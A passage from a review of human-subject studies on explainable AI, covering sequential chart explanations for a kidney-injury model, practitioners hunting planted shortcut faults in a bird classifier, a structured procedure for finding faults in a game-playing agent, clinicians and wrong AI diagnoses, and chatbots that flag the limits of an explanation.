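| Other | 0.8% |

Participants chose the last two charts most often, although those charts added the fewest correct answers. Baniecki and colleagues read the ratings as a sign that each further explanation had more impact. But the option for the last screen covered two charts, and participants had just looked at them. The question was also about influence rather than help, and an explanation can be very influential by leading someone to abandon a correct answer, as happened in case 12.

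In optional comments at the end of the study, 19 participants described advantages of more explanations. Of these, 18 mentioned more information, 13 a better understanding of the model, and 8 greater certainty. Only 2 mentioned a lower risk of mistakes, the outcome the experiment measured.

Of the 21 participants who described problems, 15 said that too many explanations require more analysis and risk mental overload, and 7 said that they could distract from the most important factors. Six asked for clear instructions, and 4 thought that extra explanations could add uncertainty. Baniecki and colleagues agree that overload is a risk and conclude that designers must carefully adjust the amount of information.

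### Did people get better at spotting errors?

The main accuracy figures and the significance tests combine the six wrong predictions with the six right ones, so they do not show whether participants got better at catching errors. One colour chart in the article shows the answers for right and wrong predictions separately, but neither the text nor the tables give an accuracy for each kind of prediction. The appendix lists the cases by number without marking which ones the model got wrong.

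The case-by-case results still limit how much participants could have improved on the wrong predictions, which are six of the 12 cases in the table. The average improvement between one chart and four was 5.0 points if these were the six cases with the smallest gains, and 22.2 points if they were the six with the largest. The same limits apply to the other six cases, which are the right predictions.

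| Step | Smallest possible average change for the wrong predictions | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|
| One chart to two | +0.6 | +22.2 |
| Two charts to four | −5.0 | +9.4 |
| One chart to four | +5.0 | +22.2 |

Participants judged the model's right and wrong predictions more accurately with four charts than with one, regardless of which cases the model got wrong. Becoming more suspicious of the model cannot explain the whole result, because that alone would have made them worse at judging the right predictions. Some of the improvement may come from people who stopped answering "I don't know", since that can raise accuracy on both kinds of prediction.

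The limits for the last two charts include both gains and losses. Participants may have caught more errors but also rejected more sound predictions, or the reverse.

The model was wrong about roughly one patient in ten in the hospital's data, compared with one in two in the experiment. A physician's overall accuracy at the hospital would therefore depend mostly on how well they judged the model's correct predictions, and the published figures are consistent with a wide range of accuracy on those.

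### What else could explain the improvement

Baniecki and colleagues had no separate control group. They compared participants' answers after four charts with the same participants' answers after one, which they call the "control group", in quotation marks. By the time participants saw four charts, they had spent longer on the patient and had already answered the same question twice. A repeated question can make people doubt their first answer, and a longer look at one chart can reveal something they missed. A group that saw only the break-down chart on all three screens would have shown how much of the 13.6-point difference came from the extra time and repetition.

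Answering three times about each patient could also have reduced the improvement, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to. Baniecki and colleagues note that participants' three answers about a patient were often similar. Participants might have done better if they had seen all four charts before answering.

In the journal article, Baniecki and colleagues argue that their one-group pretest-posttest design rules out several common problems. Differences between groups cannot matter when there is only one group, the measurement method stayed the same, and regular cycles over time could not have affected the answers. They also see the extra time as part of what a sequence offers, since anyone who goes through explanations one after another spends longer on the case. They add that readers should interpret the gains with this design in mind.

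This defence supports the claim that a person judges better after the whole sequence than at the start, but not the claim that the extra charts caused the improvement. The cause matters because a hospital could give its physicians more time with a single chart instead of building the others.

The design also cannot separate the benefit of seeing charts in sequence from the benefit of having more information, because nobody saw all four charts at once. Baniecki and colleagues chose the charts and used a questionnaire with a fixed order so that they could measure the answers at each stage. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether people should choose their own next question, and it does not test interactive use of a dashboard.

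Participants could also consult the global charts from the one-chart screen, so it was not quite a one-shot explanation. A partial dependence plot already showed them how the average prediction changed with each of the two most important features. This probably made the starting point stronger than a break-down chart alone would have been. The global charts were available from the start, so the 19.2% of answers in which participants credited a comparison with them do not count in favour of the sequence.

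Participants also never saw a screen without an explanation. Baniecki and colleagues contrast their study with one by Jesus and colleagues (2021) on fraud detection, in which participants first saw only the data, then the model's prediction, and finally an explanation. Without such a baseline, we can't tell whether the break-down chart initially helped or harmed participants. Only 2 of the 30 participants were correct after seeing it in case 8, and 3 in case 12, far fewer than coin tosses would produce. If the chart misled them, part of the later gain was a recovery from a bad first explanation.

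The choice of cases may have favoured the sequence as well. Before the main study, three specialists in explainable machine learning judged 24 patients using all the explanations. Baniecki and colleagues then kept the 12 patients on whom the specialists agreed most, to keep their own views out of the selection. But this procedure favoured patients for whom the full set of charts was clear, whether or not the break-down chart was clear on its own.

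If, for example, the four charts had brought no improvement for the 12 dropped patients, the average gain over all 24 would be 6.8 points instead of 13.6. The true figure is unknown, but a random selection of patients could well have given a smaller gain. Specialists who agree can also still be wrong. In case 8, only 6 of the 30 participants were correct with the same full set of charts.

Baniecki and colleagues also argue that the task's difficulty gives the study high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. A difficult task does leave room for improvement, but power also depends on the number of cases and on how much the effect varies among them. The study had only 12 cases, and their results varied widely.

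### How the claim changed, and how others cite it

In the abstract of the preprint, Baniecki and colleagues wrote that sequential analysis "increases the performance and confidence of human decision making". In the abstract and conclusion of the journal version, they softened this to "may increase the accuracy and confidence". However, they still wrote in the results section that the sequence increases both measures, and described the hypotheses as confirmed in the discussion. They also added a defence of the before-and-after design to the journal version.

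Other researchers have described the finding in stronger terms. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, summarise it as an improvement in "domain specialists' understanding of incorrect model predictions" compared with a single explanation. Three parts of this summary need correction:

- The participants were mostly data science students. The experiment included no group of physicians, and Baniecki and colleagues left that to future work.
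- The reported improvement covers right and wrong predictions together. Participants probably did get better at recognising the wrong ones, but the published tests do not examine them separately.
- Participants only judged whether predictions were correct, so the study measured error detection and not understanding in a broader sense.

Later in the same paper, Mindlin and colleagues more accurately describe the task as deciding whether predictions are correct. They also rightly point out that the explanations came in a fixed order. They call the sequence a drill-down, which fits the what-if profile of the top feature but not the two charts after it.

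Thirty people, most of them data science students, judged 12 selected predictions more accurately after seeing four charts than after seeing one. Most of that gain appeared when they saw how the prediction changed with its most important feature.

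## Specialists searching for faults, with and without a set procedure

In the kidney-injury study, researchers chose the charts and participants judged whether each prediction was right. People who audit a model at work, by contrast, usually know which test cases the model got wrong, but they need to find out why, and they choose which explanation to open next. Two studies from 2022 looked at this kind of search. In the first, machine-learning practitioners could use many explanations in any order. In the second, video-game players all had the same explanation, but only half followed a set procedure for examining it.

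### A bird classifier with planted faults

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, had 18 practitioners take over a model from a fictional intern that sorted photographs into ten species of bird. In a one-hour session, each practitioner had to decide whether a company could release the model and what needed fixing. Six of them had built at most one computer-vision model, five had less than four years' experience, and seven had more.

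Balayn and colleagues planted faults by choosing which photographs the model learned from. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, for example, and no photograph of another species did, so the model learned to look for the cactus. They planted four faults of this kind:

| What the model learned | Fault leads to wrong predictions | Fault hides behind right predictions |
|---|---|---|
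| An incomplete feature | Pine grosbeaks are red (the females are yellow) | Monk parakeets are green |
| An irrelevant feature | Gila woodpeckers come with a cactus | Hooded mergansers come with water |

A fifth fault was that the training photographs came from a web search and differed from those that users would take.

Error detection would miss the faults in the right-hand column. A model that recognises a merganser by the water around it still labels the bird correctly, and gets it wrong only when the merganser is photographed on land.

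The tool had several pages. One showed a confusion matrix, a table of true species against predicted species, and practitioners could click a cell to see its photographs. Each photograph came with local explanations: a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the prediction, and a list of words for what those pixels showed. Global explanations listed features such as "cactus" and showed how often the model used each one and how often it led to a correct prediction. Practitioners could also search for a feature or read which features a bird expert would use. Balayn and colleagues set no order for the pages, to see what people would do.

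A practitioner scored one point for a fault with a suitable correction and half a point for a fault without one. Practitioners found an average of 3.5 faults with corrections, and the best found seven, since one kind of fault could affect several species. Balayn and colleagues report that two-thirds of practitioners succeeded, but they do not say how many faults counted as success.

The practitioners would probably have found fewer faults on their own. After a period of free exploration, the researchers raised four specific failures with each of them. Until then, most hadn't considered that a fault could lie behind a correct prediction. Practitioners who got stuck also received hints. Some reported faults that the model did not have, but the scoring did not penalize these false alarms.

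### How practitioners moved between explanations

Practitioners followed no standard sequence. Most started from a visible failure, such as a cell of the confusion matrix with many errors. Some then formed a guess from a few saliency maps and checked it against more photographs or the global list. Others found a suspicious feature in the global list and checked whether it appeared in individual photographs.

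One finding needed both the global and the local explanation. The global list showed that the model used red to recognise pine grosbeaks. The saliency map for the only American goldfinch that the model had mistaken for a pine grosbeak showed a red area, which came from the brightness of the picture. The global list could not have revealed this alone because it contained nothing about brightness, and the saliency map alone would not have shown that red mattered for grosbeaks in general.

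Faults behind correct predictions were harder to find. Some practitioners found them by chance while investigating an error, when they saw highlights on the background of the correctly predicted photographs beside it. Others noticed "water" or "branch" in the global list and wondered why a bird classifier needed them. A third group decided to inspect the correct predictions as well as the errors.

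Experience partly explained who succeeded. Practitioners with a background in computer vision generally found more faults. Those without that background who found fewer than two did not know where to start. But three of the seven most experienced practitioners also found fewer than two. They did not want to look for faults by examining the model's features, which was what the tool was built for. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their charts and do not say whether the average of 3.5 includes them.

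Some practitioners went wrong because they stopped checking too early. One decided from a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour, then looked at other species only to confirm it, and never worked out which colours or species were affected. Others assumed that the features behind correct predictions must be sound and those behind wrong predictions unsound. That assumption would lead them to miss the model's reliance on the water behind the mergansers. They reconsidered when the researchers warned them. The global list also misled people when a striking feature in it came from only a handful of photographs. Only two of the 18 practitioners asked how the software computed the saliency maps.

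The practitioners who did well used a second explanation to test a guess from the first. This supports the idea behind drill-down sequences, but no group in the study used just one explanation, so nobody knows how many faults the same people would have found with saliency maps alone. Balayn and colleagues compare their results with their earlier interviews, in which practitioners had fewer explanations and mostly didn't check their guesses. But those interviews concerned a hypothetical model, and the practitioners had no working tool. The tool in the later study could have made checking easier regardless of how many explanations it offered.

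Several practitioners said they would have preferred less freedom and more guidance towards the right steps for each kind of failure. Balayn and colleagues found that describing how other people had used the explanations was enough to help those who were struggling. The researchers did not test this formally, but some people may lack a method more than they lack explanations.

### A debriefing method applied to AI

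Researchers at Oregon State University came to the same idea after a disappointing experiment. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how 124 people watched an agent, a program that acts on its own, play a simple strategy game. One group had no explanation, a second had saliency maps, a third had bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each move, and a fourth had both. Participants then wrote descriptions of how the agent worked, which the researchers graded.

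Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none. This is limited evidence that several explanations beat one, because the group with both did not necessarily score significantly higher than the groups with one. In a second test, participants predicted the agent's next move, and results in every group varied widely from one decision to the next.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that no type of explanation was a clear winner. In a later study with 22 students, they noticed that participants had to work out how the agent reasoned and also invent a way of working it out. They therefore wrote a procedure called After-Action Review for AI, based on a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. A facilitator leads one or more assessors through seven steps:

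1. The facilitator defines the domain, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a particular decision.
4. An assessor identifies what actually happened.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what they learned from this decision.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, an assessor writes down what they learned overall.

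Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 people, using coin flips to assign 33 to follow it and 32 to work without it. Participants were required to have at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and to have never taken a course in AI or machine learning. They knew the domain, but ten hours is a low threshold for expertise.

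The specialists watched an agent lose a version of *StarCraft II* in which two sides buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. At two points in the game, they opened an explanation of the agent's decision and looked for problems in its reasoning. Both groups saw the same tree diagram, which showed five moves the agent had considered, the opponent's expected replies, the situations the agent predicted, and its estimated chance of winning in each.

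The diagrams contained ten known faults, five at each decision. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would recover, which the rules do not allow. In another, it gave one move a more than 99% chance of winning and a nearly identical move a 0.1% chance. All ten faults had arisen naturally, but Khanna and colleagues exaggerated nine of them because people in trial runs rarely noticed the subtle ones.

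Players could recognise many of these faults from the rules of the game, without knowing how the agent worked. A physician reading an attribution chart has a harder task, because no medical rule excludes a predicted risk of 0.62.

After watching each move, the procedure group wrote down what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, while the comparison group wrote down only what the agent had done. The procedure group also answered the same three questions about every problem they reported and could add their own label. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, whereas the comparison group could move around freely. Both groups had the same tutorial on the game and predicted the agent's move before seeing it, so the comparison group also received part of the procedure.

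### More faults found, with fewer false alarms per report

Each fault was worth up to two points, one for marking its location and one for describing it correctly, with half a point for a partial description. For a participant with S points from R reports,

recall = S ÷ (2 × 10)

precision = S ÷ (2 × R).

Recall is the points a player earned divided by the points available. Precision is the points earned divided by what the player would have earned if every report had been a full hit on a different fault. If a player earns 4 of the 20 available points from 8 reports, which could have earned 16, her recall is 4/20 = 0.20 and her precision is 4/16 = 0.25. If she needs 16 reports to earn the same 4 points, her recall stays at 0.20 but her precision drops to 0.125. A player therefore cannot do well on both measures by reporting everything.

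| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it | Test | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 | t = 5.78, p < 0.0001 | – |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 | t = 4.55, p < 0.0001 | 1.12 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 | t = 2.04, p = 0.046 | 0.51 |

The effect size d is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread within them. By convention, the difference in recall is large and the difference in precision is medium.

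A greater willingness to report faults does not easily explain these results. Converted to points, recall averaged 4.7 with the procedure and 1.6 without it. Specialists using the procedure each made 6.9 more reports and earned 3.1 more points, or 0.44 points per additional report. The other group earned 0.25 points per report. People who had only become more willing to report faults would normally earn fewer points per report as they reported more.

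The evidence is weaker for precision than for recall. The p-value for the difference in precision is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the difference was no longer significant when Khanna and colleagues analysed the two types of fault separately. Precision was also low in both groups, partly because of how the researchers calculated it. Repeated reports of the same fault received no extra credit but still counted in R, as would a report of a genuine flaw outside the list of ten.

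Khanna and colleagues write that participants with the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as "six times as likely" exaggerates the difference. If 10% of the group without the procedure finds a fault, an odds ratio of six means that about 40% of the group with it does, which is four times the share. Still, more people in the procedure group found each of the ten faults, and there was one fault that nobody in the other group found.

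Even with the procedure, participants earned less than a quarter of the available points. Khanna and colleagues suspect that the two-hour sessions were too short.

Time may also explain some of the difference between the groups. The procedure group spent significantly longer on both decisions, probably because they had more questions to answer and had to finish each row. The two groups' answers to a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly, although 14 of the 65 participants did not complete it. Without a group that spent the same time searching freely, it's hard to know how much the questions contributed.

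The experiment also tested the questions, the labels and the row-by-row rule together rather than separately. Participants who labelled faults with concepts from AI, arithmetic or the game tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.5, but this may be because people who understood the faults better wrote better labels.

The experiment is strong evidence that a set procedure can help people find faults, but it isn't evidence that several explanations beat one, because both groups had the same explanation. If anything, it suggests that a single explanation with good questions may provide some of the benefit of a sequence.

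### Clinicians and wrong AI diagnoses

Neither 2022 study involved the professionals the model was meant to support. In medicine, the evidence on explanations in general is mixed. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

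Three studies from 2025 and 2026 gave clinicians several explanations, but none tested whether a follow-up explanation helps them catch a wrong AI diagnosis. In the smallest study, *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians saw three types of explanation for the likely cause of a patient's blackout. The study examined how the physicians rated the explanations, not whether the explanations exposed errors.

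Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to a test of stages. They had 28 clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians started without AI and then went through four stages of ten images each:

1. The AI's diagnosis.
2. The diagnosis and the probability of each of the three options.
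3. The same, with the suspected location of the tumour.
4. The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked within that location.

The clinicians reported significantly more stress in the third stage than in the first, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.015), but no significant change in mental demand. They all went through the stages in the same order, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the results. They also received all of a stage's information about an image at once, so the study did not test the effect of showing a second explanation after the first for the same image.

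The AI was right about 81% of the time, so the clinicians would have seen some wrong diagnoses, but Rezaeian and colleagues did not score those cases separately. They report that clinicians were slightly less accurate when the AI showed a confidence of 90% or more, and suggest that people relied on it too much. The numbers behind this claim look unreliable. The published drop is 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020) for high confidence and 8.7 points (p = 0.675) for low confidence. For both to be correct, the high-confidence estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one, but the two are about equally precise for trust, agreement and diagnosis time. Swapping the two p-values, or the two drops, would remove the discrepancy. The significant drop would then be 8.7 points, but it could belong to either level of confidence.

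Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, did include wrong AI diagnoses by design. They describe their 33 participants as physicians, though 15% were medical students. The participants saw X-ray diagnoses with one of four explanations or with a pair of them, and each single explanation or pair came with one right and one wrong diagnosis. They also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Some of the average ratings were:

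| Explanation | Completeness | Usefulness in practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap of influential areas | 2.03 | 2.42 |
| Box around the suspected disease | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 3.91 | 3.88 |
| Heatmap and report | 2.91 | 2.88 |

Participants preferred the box and the report together to either one alone, but they rated the report with a heatmap lower than the report alone, even for completeness. Differences in the example images may partly explain the lower ratings, but a second explanation doesn't always lead to higher ones.

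Participants made errors even with highly rated explanations. Across all the explanations, 50% trusted the wrong AI diagnoses. With the box and report, the best-rated combination, 32% of participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false, although the wording does not make clear whether these shares include the case in which the AI was right. Wagner and Schlippe report no significance test for these errors. Each explanation had only one wrong diagnosis, so a single difficult X-ray could make a good explanation look bad. Participants saw both parts of each pair at the same time, so the study did not test showing them in steps.

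## How readers misread one explanation, and whether follow-up questions help

Some practitioners who audited the bird classifier assumed that the features behind its correct predictions must be sound, although nothing on their screens supported this. They read the charts correctly but concluded too much from them. If readers often do this with a single explanation, a second one could supply the information they guessed at. But they might also keep their guess, because people who think they already have the answer have little reason to look for it.

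### What readers infer from four explanations

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often lay readers draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. They recruited 200 people in the UK online, and 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning.

The participants read explanations of models that predict whether a person has a high risk of a chronic disease. The models could use up to seven features, such as age, glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Both models are simple enough for software to explain exactly, so a wrong conclusion had to come from the reader, not from a faulty explanation.

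Each participant saw four explanations in random order, which had no visible effect on the scores:

| Explanation | What participants saw | What they could not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | A global ranking of features in a bar chart | Whether a feature raises or lowers the risk |
| Decision surface | A what-if profile for two features at once | How important those two features are |
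| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change that would have changed the prediction | How important the features in it are |
| Model architecture | The whole tree, or the equation with its weights | How much impact a feature has |

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but not the other.

In one counterfactual, the model would have predicted low risk for a high-risk person if their glucose level had been 150 and their BMI 29. According to a note, this was the smallest possible change, so participants could work out that a smaller one, to a glucose level of 160 and a BMI of 35, would not have been enough. The counterfactual did not show whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features for this person, but only 39% of participants recognised that this kind of statement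 could not be inferred.

The mistake is easy to make because a feature that would change the outcome sounds important. But the software searched for realistic changes that a person could act on. Age might affect the prediction more than any other feature and never appear in the explanation, because nobody can become younger.

For example, the fictional readmission patient's attribution ranked earlier admissions above haemoglobin. If the software looks only for changes she can still make, it might report that a higher haemoglobin level would have brought her score below the hospital's threshold. A physician who takes haemoglobin to be the main reason for her score will check it, but he may never look up her planned admissions, which are the best evidence that the prediction is too high.

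Participants did much better with the statements that the explanations settled:

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures were recalculated from the article's regression coefficients. For example, the coefficient of 0.53 for counterfactuals means the odds of a correct answer were e^0.53 ≈ 1.7 times as high as for model architecture. The 39% rate for counterfactuals corresponds to odds of 0.39/0.61 ≈ 0.64. Dividing by 1.7 gives odds of 0.38 for model architecture, or a rate of about 27%.

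Participants who understood an explanation well, as measured by their scores on the statements it settled, did not do significantly better on the statements it left open. With feature importance and model architecture, participants who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't. The difference in confidence was not significant with the other two explanations.

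Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand, but the evidence for this is weaker. Only the counterfactual differed significantly from the other three on the unsettled statements. Participants found model architecture the hardest to understand, yet they did not recognise its limits significantly better than those of the two easiest explanations. Readers who see the whole tree can also work out a good deal about a feature's impact, so "impossible to infer" is a debatable answer there.

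Response bias could produce the same pattern. Confused readers may choose "impossible to infer" simply because they don't know the answer, which earns them a point on every unsettled statement and loses them one on every settled statement. A confusing explanation would then appear less misleading. Participants chose this answer 1.9 times in eight on average, and about four in ten of those choices were wrong by the recalculated figures. Xuan and colleagues found that less confident participants did not choose it significantly more often, but this finding compared people, not explanations.

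The main finding doesn't depend on this. Whatever the explanation, most participants believed they could infer something that they could not.

### Choosing a second explanation to correct the first

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation to prevent the most likely misreading of the first. This avoids the very long list needed to warn readers about everything the first leaves out. The designer first writes down what the first explanation conveys, what it omits and which missing fact readers will probably make up for themselves. The second explanation should then supply the correct fact, perhaps at a different level of detail. It should repeat little of the first, but share enough context for readers to connect the two.

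They express the amount of new information as

gain(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, Y, and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, X. If Y gives the reader four facts and she already knows one of them from X, the gain is 3. If Y gives her eight facts and she already knows seven, the gain is only 1.

The terms come from information theory, but nobody can calculate them exactly here. Xuan and colleagues suggest substitutes such as the length of an explanation or the number of features in it. The pair with the largest gain is also not necessarily the best, because the gain is higher for explanations with nothing in common, and Xuan and colleagues advise against such pairs.

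In 2023, the group suggested adding feature importance to counterfactuals. In that experiment, feature importance was a global ranking. By 2025 they cited this pair as a poor match, because a counterfactual is local and the ranking is global. They now recommend adding a local attribution. For the fictional patient, an attribution would put earlier admissions above haemoglobin and so correct the physician's mistake. A global ranking might put age first, and he would learn nothing about her from that.

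Another example from Xuan and colleagues is less convincing. A model predicts someone's risk of a heart attack, and the attribution ranks cholesterol highest. The person may wrongly conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. Xuan and colleagues would add a counterfactual, which might recommend lower blood pressure together with more exercise. But this shows only that a smaller change elsewhere would be enough, and a larger reduction in cholesterol might be too. A what-if profile of cholesterol would show directly whether lowering it alone is enough.

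Unlike the grammar of explanations, this framework gives a reason to choose a particular next step, based on the mistake a reader is about to make. But Xuan and colleagues did not test any pair on readers, which they left to future work.

### Nine people who kept their first interpretation

The first results from the group were discouraging. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) reports interviews with nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The model had given a fictional applicant, Alex, a score of 31.

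Participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a set of what-if profiles, one at a time. After each, they answered the same four questions using only that explanation, although no single explanation had enough information to answer all four. The questions were which features had affected the score most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, what would happen if a feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

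People rarely noticed when an answer was missing. Seven of the nine people assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine judged importance from the shape or steepness of the what-if profiles. Four read the attribution as a guide to what to change, thinking that a feature with a negative value should increase.

Steepness seems like a reasonable measure of importance, but a simple calculation shows how it can fail. If a model adds up its features and they are independent, then

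attribution = slope × (the applicant's value − the average value).

Suppose the score rises by 2 points for each percentage point of bills paid on time and falls by 1 point for each loan. An applicant pays 90% of bills on time, which is the average, and has eight loans, when the average is three. Payments have the steeper line, but their attribution is 2 × (90 − 90) = 0, while the attribution for loans is −1 × (8 − 3) = −5. The feature with the steeper line therefore contributes nothing to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score.

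The participants next saw one dashboard with all three explanations, which together contained every answer. Many still relied on the explanation they liked best. One participant had ranked the features by the shape of their profiles and found that the attribution gave a similar ranking. The participant took this agreement as proof that profiles can rank features, so the second explanation strengthened the misreading.

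Finally, participants asked a chatbot their own questions, and it replied with a suitable further explanation. Misreadings often persisted here too. One participant read an attribution, which does rank the features, but still believed that the features in a counterfactual are the important ones. The chatbot had answered the question without mentioning that the counterfactual could not answer it.

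Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is. Every participant went through the stages in the same order. They had also stated an answer aloud before seeing the dashboard, which may have made them reluctant to change it. People who saw two explanations before forming an opinion might do better.

### Stating the limit, then filling the gap

Xuan and colleagues concluded that readers need to be told why their inference fails as well as where to find the answer. Research on teaching supports this, finding that texts that name a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct idea change more minds than texts that give only the correct idea.

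Their system, the Explanation Navigator, is a chatbot built on a large language model. When a user asks something about the explanation on screen, it works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the current explanation can answer that, using written notes on the purpose, workings and limits of each method.
3. If not, it tells the user why.
4. It shows an explanation that can answer the question and says why this one is suitable.

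The language model chooses among explanation methods but does not invent their results. Separate programs calculate those from the credit model.

In an online experiment with 316 people, each participant learned about either attributions or what-if profiles. One group saw only the explanation with a short note. A second group could question a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but did not add another explanation. A third group used the full Navigator. Each combination of group and explanation type had 51 to 54 people.

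Participants in the chatbot groups studied two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then took a test on two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four of the ten test questions had an answer in the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation added |
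|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, no answer available | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| What-if profile, no answer available | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Attribution, answer available | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

All group differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. With what-if profiles, the full Navigator also raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.4 points over the explanation alone.

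The chatbots pointed out limits again and again, so participants could simply have learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But that habit would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, and those scores rose with the full Navigator. Participants really did get better at telling the two kinds of question apart. (The published overall scores for attributions are less reliable. Four questions at 67.6% and six at 28.7% average 44.3%, whereas the article gives 49.3%.)

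The group with only the explanation took 10.1 minutes on average to finish the whole study, while the chatbot groups took about 16, so extra time and practice could explain part of the difference in results. Time and practice can hardly explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took 15.7 and 16.2 minutes. Adding a second explanation to the warning improved recognition of the limits by 16.0 points for attributions and 26.3 points for what-if profiles.

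This is some of the clearest evidence that a follow-up explanation can improve understanding of an earlier one. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast helps, because a reader who has seen a real ranking of features can more easily recognise that a curve is not one.

The experiment had no group that received the second explanation without the warning, so the claim that more explanations alone are not enough rests on the nine interviews. The Navigator may work mainly because of the warning, the second explanation or the combination, and comparing the published groups can separate only some of these effects.

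The test was also close to the training, since its questions covered the same kinds of misreading that the interviews had uncovered and the chatbot's notes described. Participants took it immediately after the training, so it didn't measure how long the lesson lasts. Even with the full system, they missed more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

### Putting questions to a human expert

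Readers can misunderstand what an explanation shows at a basic level. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let people question an expert about explanations of an image classifier. Several participants thought a heatmap showed the temperature of the animal in the photograph, and one asked how the model could measure heat from a picture.

The study had 120 participants, all students or staff at a university in Singapore. Half saw LIME explanations, which outlined the regions of a photograph that most influenced the prediction. The other half saw Grad-CAM explanations, which marked those regions with a heatmap.

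Zhang and colleagues tested objective understanding by asking participants which of three neural networks would be most accurate on new images. The networks had accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% on a standard test, but participants did not know this. Participants saw five photographs with the networks' predictions and explanations. All three networks made the same prediction for each photograph, so only the explanations could help participants choose. For a Siamese cat, for example, the best network relied on the cat's head and body, while a less accurate one relied partly on the background.

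After this first test, half of each group spent about 15 minutes in a text chat. They believed that they were talking to an automated system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The control group spent 15 minutes reading the explanations on their own. Everyone then repeated the test:

| Explanation and activity | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
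| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would have given 33%, so LIME barely helped people at first. With either method, conversation improved accuracy by 12 points more than reading did, and this advantage was statistically significant overall. On a test of five photographs, 12 points is a little more than half a question.

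Both groups took the same test twice and spent similar time on the explanations, so repetition and extra time cannot explain the advantage here, though they might in the kidney-injury study.

The conversations also gave readers new information. The experts explained what the colours meant, how the methods worked and what a neural network is, while readers in the control group didn't get these explanations. A good written introduction might have helped them just as much, so the study doesn't show that the information had to come through dialogue.

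Most of the conversations were not drill-down sequences either. Participants asked 397 questions:

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| Basic ideas about explanation methods | 95 |
| How the explanation method works | 91 |
| Basic ideas about machine learning | 85 |
| Uses, accuracy and limits of the models | 68 |
| Other explanations, or comparisons with them | 42 |
| How to read the picture | 16 |

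Only about one question in ten was about further explanations. Participants mainly wanted to understand the explanation they already had, so a system that answered every question with another chart would have left most of their questions unanswered.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they had learned. After the conversation, people who had seen LIME rated their understanding at 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and those who had seen Grad-CAM rated theirs at 5.4. Yet the LIME group chose the wrong network almost half the time, compared with less than a tenth of the time for the Grad-CAM group.

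Zhang and colleagues also made the test easier than real model selection. They picked photographs for which the most accurate network had the most sensible explanation. In practice, how sensible a heatmap looks doesn't always match how accurate the model is. The results show that conversation helped people use explanations that favored the most accurate network, but they don't show what happens when the explanations are misleading.

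### Replacing the expert with a trained model

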